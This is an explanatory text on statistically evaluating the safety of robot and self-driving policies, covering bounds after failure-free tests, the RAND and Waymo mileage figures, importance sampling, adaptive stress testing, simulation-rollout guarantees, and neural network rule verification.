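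Even when a test correctly limits false positives to 5%, more than 5% of announced improvements can be false. The main theorem in *Beyond Binary Success* is worded as if the limit meant that 95% of them are real. Suppose a lab tests 100 new policies, of which 10 are really better than the old one. With 80% power, it will find about 8 of those. At the 5% level, it may also declare 4 or 5 of the other 90 better, so more than a third of its announced improvements would be false.

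## Rare collisions and claims of zero failures

Comparing two policies by their failures requires some failures to count, but a good robot may have none during testing. Suppose a robot drives past the table of glasses 300 times without touching it, and its manufacturer advertises "zero collisions". The claim is true of those 300 trips, but a buyer wants to know how often the robot will collide over the next hundred thousand.

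### The bound after a clean record

If every trip has the same independent probability $p$ of a collision, the probability of $n$ clean trips in a row is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, we can rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05\approx 3.00$. (The Clopper-Pearson interval described earlier gives about $3.7/n$, because it reserves half of the 5% for a lower end.) Here is what that means for a robot that makes 1,000 trips a day:

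| Clean trips | Highest rate left | Collisions per day at that rate | Chance of this record if the robot collides once a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 30 | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 10 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1 | 5% |

So the advertised robot could still break something ten times a day.

A single collision raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so showing a rate below 0.1% then takes about 4,700 trips instead of 3,000. Fixing the fault does not justify deleting the collision and keeping the clean trips, because those trips tested the old policy.

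The bound also depends on whether the claim is about a single policy or the training method. In the test by Yun and colleagues, ten policies trained with PS2-RL each had no unsafe episodes in 1,000 attempts. Any one of those policies could still fail in up to 0.3% of episodes. For a claim about the training method, however, $n$ is ten, so up to $1-0.05^{1/10}$, or 26%, of new training seeds could produce a policy that fails the same test.

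### How far a car would have to drive

Driving is the best-known case of this problem, because people drive a very long way between fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the formula to self-driving cars with a mile in place of a trip. They took US human drivers in 2013 as the benchmark and calculated the distance needed at 95% confidence:

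| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the benchmark, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

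A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. "Driving to Safety" concluded that test drives alone can't demonstrate the cars' safety before they go on sale, at least when safety is measured by deaths.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula, and hardly affects the 11 billion, because the car would cause about 99 deaths over that distance. But the estimates are inaccurate for much safer cars. For a car with an 80% lower death rate than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles, which is too few, since even a car that caused no deaths would need 275 million. An exact calculation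 gives about 580 million.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, raises a different objection. Kalra and Paddock treat mileage as the only evidence about the car, but developers have other evidence before the first drive. Calculating how much the driving adds to that evidence is more realistic.

Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a robot collides once in 10,000 trips, but think there is a 10% chance that a hidden fault raises the rate to 1 in 100. After 300 clean trips, the probability of the fault falls to 0.6%. If they had started at even odds, it would fall only to 5%. This conclusion is stronger than the bound from the trips alone, but it depends on the starting odds and on the assumption that no other rates are possible. Both need their own evidence.

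### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crash record alongside rates for human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The approximate numbers of crashes below are calculated from the published reductions:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
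|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

These data are enough to show a reduction for all three outcomes. The size of the reduction in the last row is less certain because it is based on only three crashes. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% interval for that reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

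Smaller samples were enough for the more common crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a preprint on crash types, cites a 2024 comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. A comparison covering 56.7 million miles could separate crashes into eleven groups.

Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for three areas. The last three columns, calculated from its rounded rates, show how much each of those zeros is worth:

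| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Chance of none at that rate | Highest rate left, relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.004% | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% | 158% |

The zero in Los Angeles is strong evidence of an improvement. The zero in Atlanta is weaker evidence, because human drivers would also have recorded zero over the same distance about one time in seven.

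Deaths are still too rare to compare. Waymo itself says that it hasn't driven far enough for a significant result, and includes deaths in the category for serious injuries. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, about three people would die over 271 million miles. *Data*, a news article on Waymo's record in Arizona, describes one death in federal crash reports for the year to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another car. Even if that were the only death in the whole record, the upper bound would be 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09. (The comparison is rough, because the national rate covers every kind of road.)

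Waymo collected these figures about its own cars, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the institute found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. The first figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', but the IIHS warned that the sample was small.

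Both benchmarks include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so neither comparison is with a careful human driver. Jacobs adds in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Slower roads make severe crashes less likely whoever is driving. Waymo adjusts its own benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day.

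The mileage also comes from many versions of the software. Waymo pools the data because splitting it by version would leave too few crashes in each part. The total describes the service over its lifetime, and a new version could be better or worse.

### Importance sampling

A simulator can cover more distance than a fleet, but when failures are rare, nearly every ordinary simulation run is still wasted because it contains no failure. Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then corrects the failure estimate for the oversampling.

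Suppose the robot's wheels slip beside the table on 1 trip in 1,000, and half of those slips end in a collision. The true collision rate is 1 in 2,000, so 1,000 ordinary simulated trips would probably contain no collisions. The evaluator makes the wheels slip on half of the simulated trips instead:

1. Of 1,000 trips, about 500 include a slip, and about 250 of those end in a collision.
2. Slips are 500 times as common as in reality, so each of these collisions counts as 1/500 of a collision.
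3. The weighted total is 250/500, or half a collision per 1,000 trips. This is the true rate, 0.05%.

In general, let $p(x_i)$ be the real probability of the conditions in run $i$ and $q(x_i)$ their probability in the simulation. The estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ ends in a collision}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Its standard error in this example is about 0.003 percentage points. Ordinary simulation would need some 670,000 runs to be as precise.

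Now suppose that low sun blinds the camera on 1 trip in 500, and the robot then always hits the table. The true collision rate is 0.25%. If the evaluator didn't think of the sun and simulated every trip in good light, the estimate stays at 0.05%, with the same tiny standard error. Nothing in the results shows that the estimate is five times too low.

Including the sun very rarely is hardly better than leaving it out. If it appears on 1 simulated trip in 100,000, then 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss it. If it does appear, the resulting collision has a weight of 200 and pushes the estimate above 20%. The estimates are correct on average, but almost all of them are far too low.

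A partial remedy is to draw half of the runs from the real distribution, which keeps every weight at or below 2. With 1,000 runs, the evaluator would then have a 63% chance of seeing at least one collision caused by the sun. But this works only if the simulator can produce low sun.

### Adaptive stress testing

An evaluator has to know which conditions cause failures in order to make them common. Adaptive stress testing searches for those conditions. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for a system that keeps aircraft from colliding.

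The policy under test stays fixed, while a second agent controls the disturbances, such as wheel slips, sensor errors and the movements of pedestrians. It learns by trial and error:

1. At each step, the second agent chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. This is a small penalty for a common disturbance and a large one for a rare one.
2. If the run ends without a collision, the agent pays a further large penalty, which grows with the distance by which the robot missed the obstacle. This guides the search towards near misses and then collisions.
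3. After many runs, the evaluator keeps the collision with the highest total reward.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a collision. For example, a crash might follow either one big slip with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or three small slips in a row with a probability of 5% each. The big slip is more likely, because the three small slips together have a probability of $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000.

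The collision rate is the total probability of all the sequences that end in a collision, so it can be much higher than the probability of that one sequence. Suppose the camera's estimate of the distance to the table can also be wrong in 1,000 different ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and each leading to a crash. Together these errors cause a collision on 1% of trips, ten times as many as the big slip, but the search would still rank the slip first.

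The number of collisions a search finds isn't a collision rate, because a longer search finds more of them even when the policy hasn't changed. If the search finds none, the policy may be safe, or the search may have missed the conditions that cause collisions. Each collision found gives engineers a concrete failure to reproduce and fix, and a condition to make more common in importance sampling.

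### Bounds from simulated runs

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, return to plain random sampling and calculate what a limited number of simulated runs can guarantee. Their bounds hold for any policy and any distribution of outcomes. Their bound on the failure probability is the upper end of the Clopper-Pearson interval, with the whole permitted error rate $\delta$ in place of 2.5%. With no failures in $n$ runs and $\delta=0.05$, it is again about $3/n$.

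They also bound the average cost and the CVaR, but only if the highest possible cost is known. Without a maximum, one unseen disaster could make either of them arbitrarily large. These bounds can be very loose. Suppose a policy has zero cost in 1,000 test episodes, and no episode can cost more than 1,000. At 95% confidence, the bound on the average cost of the worst tenth is

$$\frac{1}{0.1}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln 0.05}{2\times 1{,}000}}\times 1{,}000\approx 387$$

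That is far above the usual budget of 25, even though the policy incurred no cost. With 100 episodes per policy, as in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, the formula gives nothing lower than the maximum of 1,000.

When no observed episode has a cost, the failure bound gives a much tighter limit than the general formula. At most 0.3% of episodes have any cost, and even if each of those has a cost of 1,000, the average over the worst tenth of episodes is at most 30. Lowering that limit below 25 would take about 1,200 episodes without any cost, compared with about 240,000 under the general formula.

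An evaluator can turn a bound into a safety test by setting a limit and accepting the policy only if the upper bound does not exceed it. An unsafe policy passes with probability at most $\delta$. Vincent and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged body called Ant, whose torso had to stay within a range of heights in at least 70% of runs. They used only ten runs per test and allowed an error rate of 20%. They repeated the test 1,000 times for each of 20 randomly generated sequences of movements, and the acceptance rates closely matched the theory.

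According to the formula, this test accepts a policy if it fails at most once in ten runs. A policy that succeeds exactly 70% of the time would be accepted in 15% of tests. But one that succeeds 90% of the time would be rejected in 26% of tests, so a rejection after ten runs is only weak evidence against a policy.

The guarantees assume that the runs are independent and that the simulator reproduces the real robot and its surroundings exactly, which no simulator does. If the real failure probability could exceed the simulated one by up to $\alpha$ (a margin here, not the level of CVaR), Vincent and colleagues add $\alpha$ to the bound. After 3,000 clean simulated runs, a margin of 1 percentage point raises the bound from 0.1% to 1.1%, and no number of additional simulated runs can bring it below 1%. The evaluator needs physical runs to justify a smaller margin, and rare failures are just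 as hard to count in those runs.

Picking the policy with the lowest bound also weakens the guarantee, just as picking the best checkpoint inflates a success rate. The correction for $m$ policies, which is nearly the same as Bonferroni's, is to use a stricter error rate for each one:

$$\bar\delta=1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$$

When a checkpoint is chosen as the best of 20, the upper bound on its collision rate after a test with no collisions rises from about $3/n$ to $6/n$. A developer who doesn't mention the other 19 would claim a bound half as high as the evidence supports.

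### Checking every input to a policy

Another way to deal with rare failures is to examine the policy itself. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2021), in *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, did this for a small simulated boat that steers between obstacles using 15 distance readings and the position of its target. They trained it with two methods, PER and PEPPO, both of which reached the target in about 95% of attempts. They then checked the best policies from three training seeds against three rules:

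- With an obstacle close on the left, go straight or turn right.
- With an obstacle close on the right, go straight or turn left.
- With obstacles close on both sides, go straight.

The check feeds ranges of readings through the network instead of single values. For example, if a reading $x$ lies between 0 and 0.24, then $1-2x$ lies between 0.52 and 1. Doing this layer by layer gives a range for every output. If the range for a forbidden turn lies entirely below those for the permitted actions, the network never chooses that turn for readings in the ranges checked.

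The calculated ranges can be too wide, because the method forgets that two quantities depend on the same reading. It would put $x-x$ between −0.24 and 0.24, although the answer is always 0. When the result is unclear, the program therefore splits the region into smaller pieces and checks each one separately. The share of the region that breaks the rule is called the violation, shown here as a percentage:

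| Obstacle close on | PER, seeds 1, 2 and 3 | PEPPO, seeds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The left | 9.3, 5.3, 0.0 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 |
| The right | 3.0, 4.1, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.7 |
| Both sides | 7.1, 6.9, 3.4 | 3.6, 6.3, 3.1 |

Marchesini and colleagues chose all of these PER policies for their high success rates. With an obstacle on the left, the policies from the first seed broke the rule in 9.3% of the region and those from the third seed in none of it, a difference that success rates alone would not have revealed.

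A violation of zero covers every combination of readings in the region, which no number of test runs can do. A violation of 9.3% is a share of the possible readings, and the boat doesn't encounter them all equally often. Marchesini and colleagues call the violation an upper bound on the probability of undesired behaviour, which would be true if the boat's readings were spread evenly over the region. A boat that often encounters the readings that lead it to break the rule could do so much more than 9.3% of the time.

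Each rule also covers only a single decision. A boat can obey all three and still drift into an obstacle on a wave, or hit one that its sensor missed. The check can still be useful while the boat is moving. The boat makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and searching the list of bad regions took less than 0.09 seconds, so a controller could block a forbidden turn before it happens.

The newer check by He and colleagues also covers where the robot's actions could take it, so it can reveal a possible collision even when each decision looks reasonable. But they apply it along recorded trajectories, so it doesn't cover hazards the robot never approached in those runs.
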